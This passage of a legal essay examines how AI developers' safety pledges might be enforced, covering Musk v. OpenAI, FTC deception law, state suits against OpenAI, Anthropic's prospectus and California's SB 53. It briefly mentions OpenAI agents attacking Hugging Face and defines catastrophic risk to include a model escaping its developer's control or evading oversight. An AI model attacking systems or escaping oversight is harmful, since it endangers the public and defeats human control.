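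The suppliers, by contrast, had promised to maintain certain working conditions, but they made that promise to Wal-Mart, so it gave the workers no claim against Wal-Mart. The workers also argued that Wal-Mart had negligently failed to protect them and had profited unfairly from their mistreatment. The court held that Wal-Mart had never undertaken to protect them, and that their connection with it was too remote for them to claim its profits.

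An AI company could use the same reasoning to defend its safety framework. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attaches a penalty to its competitor clauses, so a judge might infer that neither had accepted a duty. A plaintiff could reply that "we commit to pause" is more direct than anything in Wal-Mart's paragraph. But most people who read a safety framework have only a web page to rely on, without even the signed contract that the workers could point to.

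### *Musk v. OpenAI*

The biggest lawsuit over an AI company's promises ended at trial in May 2026 without a ruling on whether the company had broken them. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He said he gave the money on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, in *Musk v. Altman*.

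Musk's evidence for these conditions came largely from emails and conversations. In September 2017 he threatened to stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Literally, this described only his attitude, but as a reply to a demand for commitment it could easily have sounded like a promise. Brockman was more careful in his private notes that November, writing that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted both men in her order of 15 January 2026 (FindLaw, *Musk v. Altman*).

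Musk began with many legal theories and had dropped or lost several by the time of the trial. The table shows the main ones.

| Claim | What Musk alleged | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Implied contract | He and the founders had an agreement, shown by what they said and did | Musk gave it up in October 2025, when the judge made him choose between claims |
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI used his gifts for something other than the purpose he had attached | Went to trial; rejected as too late |
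| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI unfairly kept the benefit of his money | Went to trial; rejected as too late |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | Altman and Brockman reassured him while planning a for-profit company, and OpenAI breached a duty of trust | Survived the January order; Musk dropped both just before trial |
| Helping OpenAI breach its duties (against Microsoft) | Microsoft knew of the breach and assisted it | Went to trial; the jury had no need to decide it |
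| Interference with contract, and unjust enrichment (against Microsoft) | Microsoft disrupted his agreement with OpenAI and profited unfairly | The judge rejected both in January 2026 |

The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI had a contract with Musk, and the charitable-trust claim did not require one. A charitable trust exists when someone hands over property and shows that they intend the recipient to hold it for a particular charitable purpose. A gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not.

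OpenAI (2025) asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to reject without a trial all four remaining claims against it, arguing that Musk had given money for its general purposes. She refused. She held that a donor can create a trust for a purpose the charity already pursues, and that the trial would have to settle whether Musk had attached his two conditions. Her ruling helps future donors, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

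Musk narrowed the case in April by dropping his fraud claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. That was the first question on their form, so they never reached his allegations that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission (Daily Journal, 2026, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). They also didn't consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

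Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment. He said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. But Altman had sent him proposed terms for a for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement of it in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". The jury's verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she said a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

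Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he might find it difficult. Appeal courts usually defer to findings of fact, such as when a person knew enough to sue. Later that summer, the International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) described a different appeal, which Musk's company xAI had brought in a trade secrets case.

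OpenAI won the case because of a time limit. As the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out, such a verdict does not decide whether the complaint was right, so the court did not find that OpenAI had kept its founding promises. The time limit could also be a problem for other plaintiffs. If a company abandons a promise gradually, someone who waits for a clear breach may miss the deadline, but someone who sues earlier may not yet have enough evidence.

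### Why attorneys general enforce a charity's purposes

Musk reached trial only because the judge accepted that a donor may enforce a charitable trust. A charity's purposes are meant to benefit the public, so the charity usually owes its duty to no particular person. States therefore assign enforcement of those purposes to their attorneys general. If any member of the public could sue, a charity might spend its money defending itself against people who disliked its decisions.

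Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court ruled that people with a special interest, such as a charity's trustees, could sue as well. The court saw practical problems in leaving enforcement to one official, but it also wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public.

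The law later became more favorable to donors. In 2005 a California appeal court let a donor sue after the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and failed to appoint a qualified person. The second version of the Restatement of Trusts, a companion to the one on contracts, had excluded donors from those who could sue, but the third included them. Gonzalez Rogers followed the third version and also held that Musk had not lost his right to sue by sending his money through intermediaries. Her reasoning would not help ChatGPT users or worried citizens who have given OpenAI no money for a charitable purpose.

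An attorney general can negotiate as well as sue, as California's and Delaware's did when they obtained commitments from OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring. But if an attorney general does nothing, a citizen can seldom compel them to act. Charity law would not help enforce the pause pledge in any case, because Anthropic is a company with shareholders, not a charity.

### What a court could order

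A plaintiff who wins a contract case normally receives enough money to put her where she would have been if the other side had kept its promise, but she must prove the amount with reasonable certainty. When the boxer Jack Dempsey backed out of a fight, the promoter sued him for lost profits. An Illinois court ruled in 1932 that the profits were too speculative. The promoter could recover only what it had spent between signing the contract and Dempsey's breach, according to a student outline from NYU Law.

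Putting a dollar value on risk is even harder. Suppose, using invented figures, that skipping a pause raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 2%. The expected cost rises by $100 million, or about 30 cents for each of 330 million Americans. There is also a 98% chance that no disaster happens, and people who have lost nothing rarely win damages for breach of contract. If the disaster does happen, its victims can prove their losses, but they must also show that a pause would have prevented them. The employee is in a better position, because if she spent two years in a job that paid $100,000 a year less than the one she turned down, she can at least document a loss of $200,000.

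If money would not be an adequate remedy, a court may order a company to do what it promised or to stop what it is doing. Courts do this most readily for land, because every plot is different. In *Normile v. Miller* (1985), a North Carolina case that Davis reprints, the trial court ordered a woman to transfer her property to the buyer whose offer she had accepted.

Money would be a poor substitute for preventing a catastrophe, so a plaintiff with a valid contract would have a good argument for a court order making the company pause. Whether a judge could enforce the order would depend on its wording. She could order a company not to train a named model until a named laboratory had approved its safeguards. An order to delay until there was a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk was contained would be much harder to enforce, because she would have to assess the argument herself.

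The plaintiff would also need the order quickly. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction before trial, but normally only if the plaintiff shows that they will probably win. Musk asked for one in December 2024 to stop OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. She took the possible harm seriously enough to offer a faster trial that autumn. Fortune (2025) reported that she also strongly indicated she would be inclined to block the conversion if there was a trust.

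The trial did not begin until late April 2026. OpenAI had restructured in 2025, so Musk had to ask the court to undo the change. He also asked it to remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages. Someone who wanted to stop a training run would have even less time, because a run may take only a few months. The company would probably have finished the model before the trial began.

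## Penalties for misleading statements about safety

A regulator who sues a company for deception over a pledge to pause needs to show only that the company's words gave a false impression about something important. Unlike a plaintiff in a contract case, the regulator does not have to prove that the company owed anyone a pause.

### False claims, false promises and changed plans

Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, announces in January that outside experts test every model it releases. It also says it will pause training if a model becomes too dangerous to control.

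If no outsider has tested Alder's latest model, the claim about testing was false when Alder made it. This is the easiest kind of deception to prove, because records usually show whether the tests took place.

Alder may also have promised a pause that it never intended to carry out. Courts treat such a promise as a lie about a present fact, the speaker's intentions. In *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885), an English court held company directors liable for a prospectus that told lenders their money would improve the business, when the directors wanted it to pay pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen remarked that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. Intentions are harder to prove, though, because breaking a promise does not show that the speaker never meant to keep it. A plaintiff therefore usually needs private documents, such as the notes by Greg Brockman that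 Musk used against OpenAI.

If Alder did intend to pause but changed its mind in June because Birch had caught up, its January statement was true. But if Alder leaves the pledge on its website, the pledge will mislead anyone who reads it in July about Alder's current plans. Anthropic largely avoided this problem in February 2026 by publishing its new policy when it dropped the old pledge, so it would be hard to show that the old text misled anyone after that date.

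### The FTC's test applied to a pledge

The Federal Trade Commission set out its test for deception in a policy statement in 1983. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

If Alder trains a model past its danger threshold while the pledge to pause is still on its website, the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

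The pledge would probably mislead readers into thinking that Alder had stopped. A right to revise the policy would not help Alder much, because it had not used that right. The FTC also judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on ordinary people, not by how a contracts lawyer would read it.

Whether consumers acted reasonably depends on who they were. Few people who pay for a chatbot read a safety framework, but many may see a summary in an advertisement or a blog post. If Alder aimed the pledge at corporate buyers, the FTC would ask how a reasonable corporate buyer would understand it, and might expect that buyer to read the small print.

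The parties would probably argue most about materiality. Alder could say that its pledge to pause had no effect on sales, because a pause protects the world at large and does not make the chatbot better at its job. However, the FTC generally presumes that express claims are material. Anthropic has also told investors in a draft prospectus that it believed "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI, as Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. A company that has told investors this would find it awkward to tell a regulator that customers do not care about its safety promises.

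A company's reports on its own progress may be easier to challenge than its pledges. On its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. The claim that it is meeting a commitment is about the present, so evidence could disprove it. "Working towards" is much safer for the company, as is its current promise to "strongly consider" a pause.

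### What the FTC has done so far

Shortly after the White House commitments of July 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* that the FTC could enforce them. The firm pointed out that company leaders had affirmed the commitments in public and that some companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. It had also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own rules.

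These precedents fit the more specific commitments best. Whether a company had outsiders test a model is a yes-or-no question, like whether it had a current Privacy Shield certification. Kelley Drye conceded that the vaguer commitments left companies "wiggle room". It also acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements, which means judges have seldom tested the agency's reasoning.

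One of those settlements involved Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' details without their consent, but it began renting the details to marketers and only later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that the original promise had been false, and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to people who had supplied their details under the old one. The company gave up the roughly $4,600 it had earned from the rentals. A company's general right to revise a policy may therefore not let it apply the changes to what customers have already given it. But a pledge to pause has no close equivalent to those details, because users do not give the company anything that it would misuse by continuing.

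The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, though it can order the company to stop and then seek fines of more than $50,000 for each breach of the order. Facebook paid no fine when it settled FTC charges over its privacy promises in 2012, but it agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the agency alleged that it had broken the resulting order. Such orders commonly last 20 years, so a settlement over a safety pledge could legally bind a company to a policy it was previously free to change.

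The FTC has already applied deception law to claims about what AI can do, including in a January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". On 1 July 2026, the agency issued a draft policy statement on AI systems with undisclosed aims, with comments due by the end of that month, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog from the law firm Covington. Under the draft, a company may be deceiving users if it secretly steers its model's answers towards ideological or other goals that users would not expect, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Honest mistakes caused by the technology's limits generally would not count as deception.

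Covington's summary of the draft does not mention safety pledges, but the FTC's reasoning would be relevant to them. The FTC treats companies' general marketing of AI as an implied claim about how it works. It also thinks that a disclosure buried in the terms of service does not correct a misleading impression. By the same logic, a company could not advertise a firm commitment to pause and then rely on an obscure clause to drop it.

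On 30 September a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation into the dangers AI poses to consumers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The agency is looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and may formally demand information (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). It was also expected to question executives and examine METR (NDTV Profit, *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*). The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so it was not simply a reaction to that incident.

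The investigation could produce the internal records that outsiders lack, but as of 1 October 2026 the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). More than three years after Kelley Drye's article, neither the FTC nor any American court is known to have penalised a company for breaking a frontier-safety pledge.

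### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida has come closest to asking a court to do so. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 under a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Florida's test for deception closely resembles the FTC's, and every state has a broadly similar law.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI includes a count for deception. The state accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT was safe, partly by presenting safety as core to its mission, and of falsely claiming that ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing. Most of the case is about harm to users. Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides and helped people who went on to commit murder, and that OpenAI failed to protect children.

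The state cites two of OpenAI's safety commitments. One is the promise to give 20% of its computing power to the superalignment team. Florida alleges that the team received only 1% to 2%, and quotes a researcher who said most of this was on the oldest machines "with the worst chips". The other is the Preparedness Framework. According to the complaint, the framework called for extensive testing of high-risk systems, but OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and evaluated the model in one week.

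Florida cites both commitments as evidence that OpenAI said one thing about safety and did another, but does not ask the court to enforce them. The state therefore does not have to prove that the 20% pledge was a binding promise, though it must still show that OpenAI's statements would have misled reasonable consumers in Florida. The claim about testing is probably stronger than the one about the mission, because a court can compare what OpenAI said about its tests with what it did. Whether the company was truly dedicated to safety is a much vaguer question. Much of the evidence comes from press interviews, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

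Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The total depends on what counts as one violation. If a misleading web page is a single violation, the maximum fine is trivial for OpenAI. If the page misled a million users and the court counts each user as a violation, the maximum is $10 billion. Courts rarely go that far, but their counting can still greatly affect the total. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 a violation.

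In September Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November, according to a Reuters report published by Hindustan Times as *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and would work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

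Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, in courts across the country. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. As Reuters describes them, the suits are about dangerous conduct, not a broken pledge. In November, New York set up an AI enforcement unit for such cases.

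### Who can sue in California

Most leading American AI developers are based in California, which has two broad laws on misleading business conduct. The unfair-competition law, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The false-advertising law, section 17500, prohibits statements to the public that a company knows, or should know, are untrue or misleading. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under either law. Private plaintiffs can seek a court order and their money back, but not damages.

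The best-known case under these laws also concerned a company's claims about its own ethics. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of using sweatshops in Asia, and the company defended itself in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued in 1998, alleging that Nike had made false statements about pay and working conditions. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate and that the First Amendment protected what it said.

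In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled four to three for Kasky, holding that a company's factual claims about its own operations are commercial speech when made to promote its products. The Constitution protects commercial speech less than other speech, and doesn't protect it at all if it is false or misleading. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it. Nike then settled by paying $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group, so no court ruled on whether Nike's statements were false.

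The reasoning would plausibly cover a safety framework, because a statement such as "Outside experts tested this model" is a factual claim about a company's own operations, and customers are among the framework's readers. A chief executive's essay on whether governments should slow down AI would be much closer to public debate, though any passages describing what his own company did might not be.

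Kasky could not bring the same case today. He sued on the public's behalf, as any Californian then could, and did not claim that Nike had misled him into buying anything. In 2004 the state's voters limited private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about. A customer can still meet this requirement. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let buyers sue over locks that were labelled "Made in U.S.A." but contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the buyers said they would not have bought them if the labels had been accurate.

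A Claude subscriber who chose the product because of a false safety claim could make the same argument. If she had paid $20 a month for two years, she could recover at most $480, and a court might award less because she had the use of Claude. Her case would become expensive for Anthropic only if she sued on behalf of many other subscribers, and they would need to have seen much the same claim. That might be hard to prove, since few customers read safety frameworks.

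A competitor could sue under the federal Lanham Act if false advertising cost it sales. But a slogan such as "We lead the industry on safety" would probably count as puffery, a boast too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A federal appeals court reached that conclusion in 2000 about the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." after Pizza Hut sued.

### The suit to freeze frontier development

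On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups brought a far more ambitious case under the unfair-competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their most capable current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

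The groups argue that developing systems nobody can reliably control is itself an unfair practice; they do not accuse the companies of breaking their safety pledges. They say such development violates California's policy of promoting safe frontier AI, creates a public nuisance and threatens computer systems with unauthorised access. They cite the Hugging Face attack and a California law that prevents AI developers from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously.

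The plaintiffs use the companies' own statements about danger as evidence against them. They cite Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate in 2025 of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They also cite a passage on whether the entire insurance industry could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, from a filing Anthropic made with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) two days before the suit.

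To have standing, the groups must show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from these models, according to *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. This argument has a good precedent in a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling, which held that the California Medical Association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time countering a policy that threatened its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count, so the companies will probably look closely at how the nonprofits used their time.

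Even if the groups have standing, they are asking a lot of one state judge. She would have to accept that building AI models is a nuisance, largely because of harm that has not yet happened. She would also have to decide when one model is more capable than another, although a new model may be better at programming and worse at something else. The case had just begun when Athrappully described it.

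| Action | Does it rest on a broken pledge, a misleading claim or dangerous conduct? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation | Possible misleading claims and unfair conduct | Confirmed 30 September; no violation announced by 1 October |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Dangerous conduct and misleading claims, with two allegedly broken safety commitments as evidence | Filed in June; motion for outside oversight pending in November |
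| Eight states v. OpenAI | Dangerous conduct | Filed in October; no ruling reported by mid-November |
| New York's AI enforcement unit | None of these, because it is not a lawsuit | Set up in November |
| Nonprofits v. five developers | Dangerous conduct, with the companies' own warnings as evidence | Filed 12 November; no ruling reported by mid-November |

### What investors can claim

Investors have stronger rights than customers, especially when a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its preliminary prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

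A prospectus is part of the registration statement that a company must file with the SEC. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares from the offering can sue if the registration statement was materially false or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they usually do not need to have read the prospectus. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they checked the facts with reasonable care, but the company cannot.

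Suppose Anthropic's prospectus had described safety tests that never took place, and its shares fell to $60 when the truth came out. An investor who paid the offering price of $83 could claim $23 a share. One who paid $111.50 on the first day would have lost $51.50 but could claim only $23, because damages exclude anything paid above the offering price. If all 980 million shares qualified, the claims would total about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce this by proving that part of the fall had another cause, such as a general drop in technology shares.

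These claims depend on the share price. If Anthropic skipped a promised pause and its shares rose, investors would have no loss to recover, however dangerous the decision was for everyone else.

### The statements in Anthropic's prospectus

Much of what Anthropic wrote about its aims is too general to support a legal claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reported that the company calls developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit its "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times, but adds that "we cannot assure you" it will achieve this. Kreps and other experts interviewed by the Associated Press thought the company had left itself wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Google's 2004 prospectus featured its motto "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally binding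 either.

Courts have treated even formal codes of conduct as aspirational. When the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard resigned in 2010 after breaching the company's ethics code, shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claim in 2017, reasoning that such a code does not guarantee that everybody follows it. Anthropic could make the same argument about parts of its RSP, but it would be weaker for a specific factual statement, such as a claim that a named safeguard was in place on a certain date.

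Some statements in the prospectus are more specific. Anthropic says it has strict guardrails and trusted-access programmes, which control who can use its more dangerous capabilities (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). If those programmes did not exist, or worked very differently from the description, investors might have a case. But a single failure would not make the description false, because Anthropic also warns that safeguards may be circumvented, outdated or accidentally disabled. It says that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement call, and does not guarantee that it will decide correctly (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

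The Supreme Court explained when companies are liable for opinions in a prospectus, often introduced with "we believe", in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it over some of them. The Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for that opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to know. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice.

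Suppose an AI company writes, "We believe our safeguards are adequate." If its directors sincerely believe this after careful tests, they are probably protected even if a disaster follows. If their own safety team had told them the week before that the safeguards did not work, investors could argue that the company hid an important fact about its opinion. They would not have to show that the directors were lying. One dissenting engineer might not be enough, since the Court noted that investors do not expect every fact to support an opinion.

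Warnings can also mislead if a company presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, because it had discovered a serious privacy failure, kept it quiet, and then referred investors to old warnings that such failures were possible. Anthropic warns that AI progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). That warning would become a legal problem if investors could show that Anthropic's safety staff had already fallen behind when it filed. The company reduced this risk by mentioning some past incidents, including a Chinese state-sponsored group's misuse of Claude Code in 2025.

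### Why a first sale of shares gets no safe harbour

Under a 1995 law, public companies are normally not liable in private lawsuits for a forward-looking statement that turns out to be wrong if they clearly label it and add meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot show that they knew it was false. Statements of future plans count as forward-looking, so this safe harbour could cover "we will pause if a model crosses the threshold".

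Congress excluded initial public offerings from the statute's protection. The usual explanation is that a company selling shares for the first time has a strong incentive to exaggerate, while investors have little history to check its forecasts against. Anthropic therefore cannot rely on the statute for plans it described in its prospectus, though courts may still conclude that specific, prominent warnings made an optimistic forecast harmless.

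It is less clear how the law treats a pledge Amodei made on the day of the listing. He wrote that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Because the pledge was not in the prospectus, investors would probably have to rely on Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, which would require them to show that Amodei knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Anthropic might claim the safe harbour, and investors could reply that Amodei made the pledge in connection with the offering.

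The pledge would be hard to disprove anyway, since Anthropic decides when it has enough confidence. The prospectus is also more cautious than Amodei's statement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow the pace of AI progress only if the whole industry does. The statement does not strictly contradict this, because a company can take time over each model without trying to slow AI progress overall. Still, someone who heard only the statement might expect more than the prospectus offers.

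### Whether the threat of liability silences companies

One objection to these penalties is that they apply only to companies that make statements about safety. A developer that publishes no safety framework cannot break one, and lawyers may advise developers that do publish one to remove anything specific.

Nike's behaviour supports this concern. After losing in the California Supreme Court in 2002, the company withheld that year's corporate responsibility report and limited its public appearances in the state. The nonprofits' lawsuit gives AI companies a similar reason for caution, because the plaintiffs quote executives who were unusually frank about the danger of AI. The plaintiffs would have had less to quote from executives who had always called AI harmless.

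Puffery makes the problem worse. "We take safety seriously" carries almost no legal risk, while a regulator can check a pledge like "we will devote 20% of our computing power to safety." Anthropic may already have been responding to this incentive to be vague when it drafted its prospectus. Wang and Soni found that the prospectus did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, although the company had recently said that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in one sample week in July. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as wanting to look like a normal company to investors.

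But companies also have commercial reasons to speak. They want customers, recruits and regulators to trust them, and they lose some of that trust if they stop making specific claims. In 2005, a year after voters made lawsuits like Kasky's much harder to bring, Nike resumed publishing its reports and named its supplier factories. That timing fits the view that the risk of being sued had kept Nike quiet, but it also shows that the company wanted to publish once the risk fell.

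The law also lets a company make specific statements about its plans. It may announce a plan, describe it accurately, and say so promptly if the plan changes. It cannot safely claim tests it did not run or leave up a pledge it has already abandoned. If fear of liability removes only those statements, the public loses nothing of value. But the public does lose something when a careful company deletes an accurate statement because defending it in court would be expensive, and deception law has no remedy for that.

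Companies cannot always stay silent, however. Securities law obliged Anthropic to explain its risks to investors, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that these took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SB 53 likewise requires the companies it covers to publish safety frameworks, and it also prohibits certain false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that must publish cannot avoid a penalty for misleading statements by saying nothing, though it may still choose the vaguest wording that the law allows.

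## Laws that hold a company to its own safety framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53 and adopted in September 2025, requires each large AI developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The company decides most of what the framework contains, but the words "comply with" make following it a legal duty. A legislature could instead write detailed safety rules itself, but they might be out of date before they took effect.

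Suppose Alder, the invented company, writes in its safety framework that it will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model can help people make biological weapons. Alder then releases one without that test. Before SB 53, the state would have needed to show that the framework misled people. Now the release itself breaks the law, and the state does not have to show that anyone read the framework, gave Alder something in return for it or lost money. Most private plaintiffs would fail to show these things, and SB 53 does not help them, because only the attorney general can sue under the act over a broken framework.

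### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only large developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, need a framework. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the section on penalties mentions only large developers.

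"Catastrophic risk" covers only a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

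The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased model weights and plans for serious incidents. The company must also explain how it manages risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the law only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject. It doesn't set thresholds or specify safeguards, so a company could probably comply by writing that it consults outside assessors when it thinks they would help.

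Under SB 53, by the time a large developer releases a new model, it must have published a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Google excused its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying that the release was experimental. That excuse would be harder to make under SB 53, which exempts a model only if the company shares it mainly for development or evaluation.

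Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments removed the assessments from the law's public disclosure requirements.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages it and about whether a large developer is following its framework. Another late amendment exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption covers only what a company says, so a company that sincerely misreads its framework and skips a safeguard has still failed to comply, though a judge might set a lower penalty because the mistake was sincere.

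Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a judge would have to decide whether a company that skips a test and releases the model has broken the law once or several times.

### Changing the framework

Under SB 53, a company can change its own legal duty by revising its framework, whereas a legal duty normally lasts until a legislature, court or regulator removes it. The company must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

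The deadline lets a company publish a change after making it, but the law's text does not settle whether the company can rely on the change in the meantime. Suppose Alder drops its promise of outside testing on 1 March, releases an untested model on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. Alder would argue that it followed the framework as amended. The attorney general could reply that the law requires a company to follow a framework it has published, so an unpublished change does not excuse the release. Anthropic's own procedure for amending its RSP does not leave this question open.

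The justification can be weak. "Our main rival has stopped doing this" would seem to be enough, if true. The duty to explain still has some value, because a company that gave a false reason could break the ban on misleading statements.

### Employees who report a breach

The attorney general will often need someone inside the company to reveal that it has ignored its framework. SB 53 protects employees who do this and lets them sue if the company retaliates.

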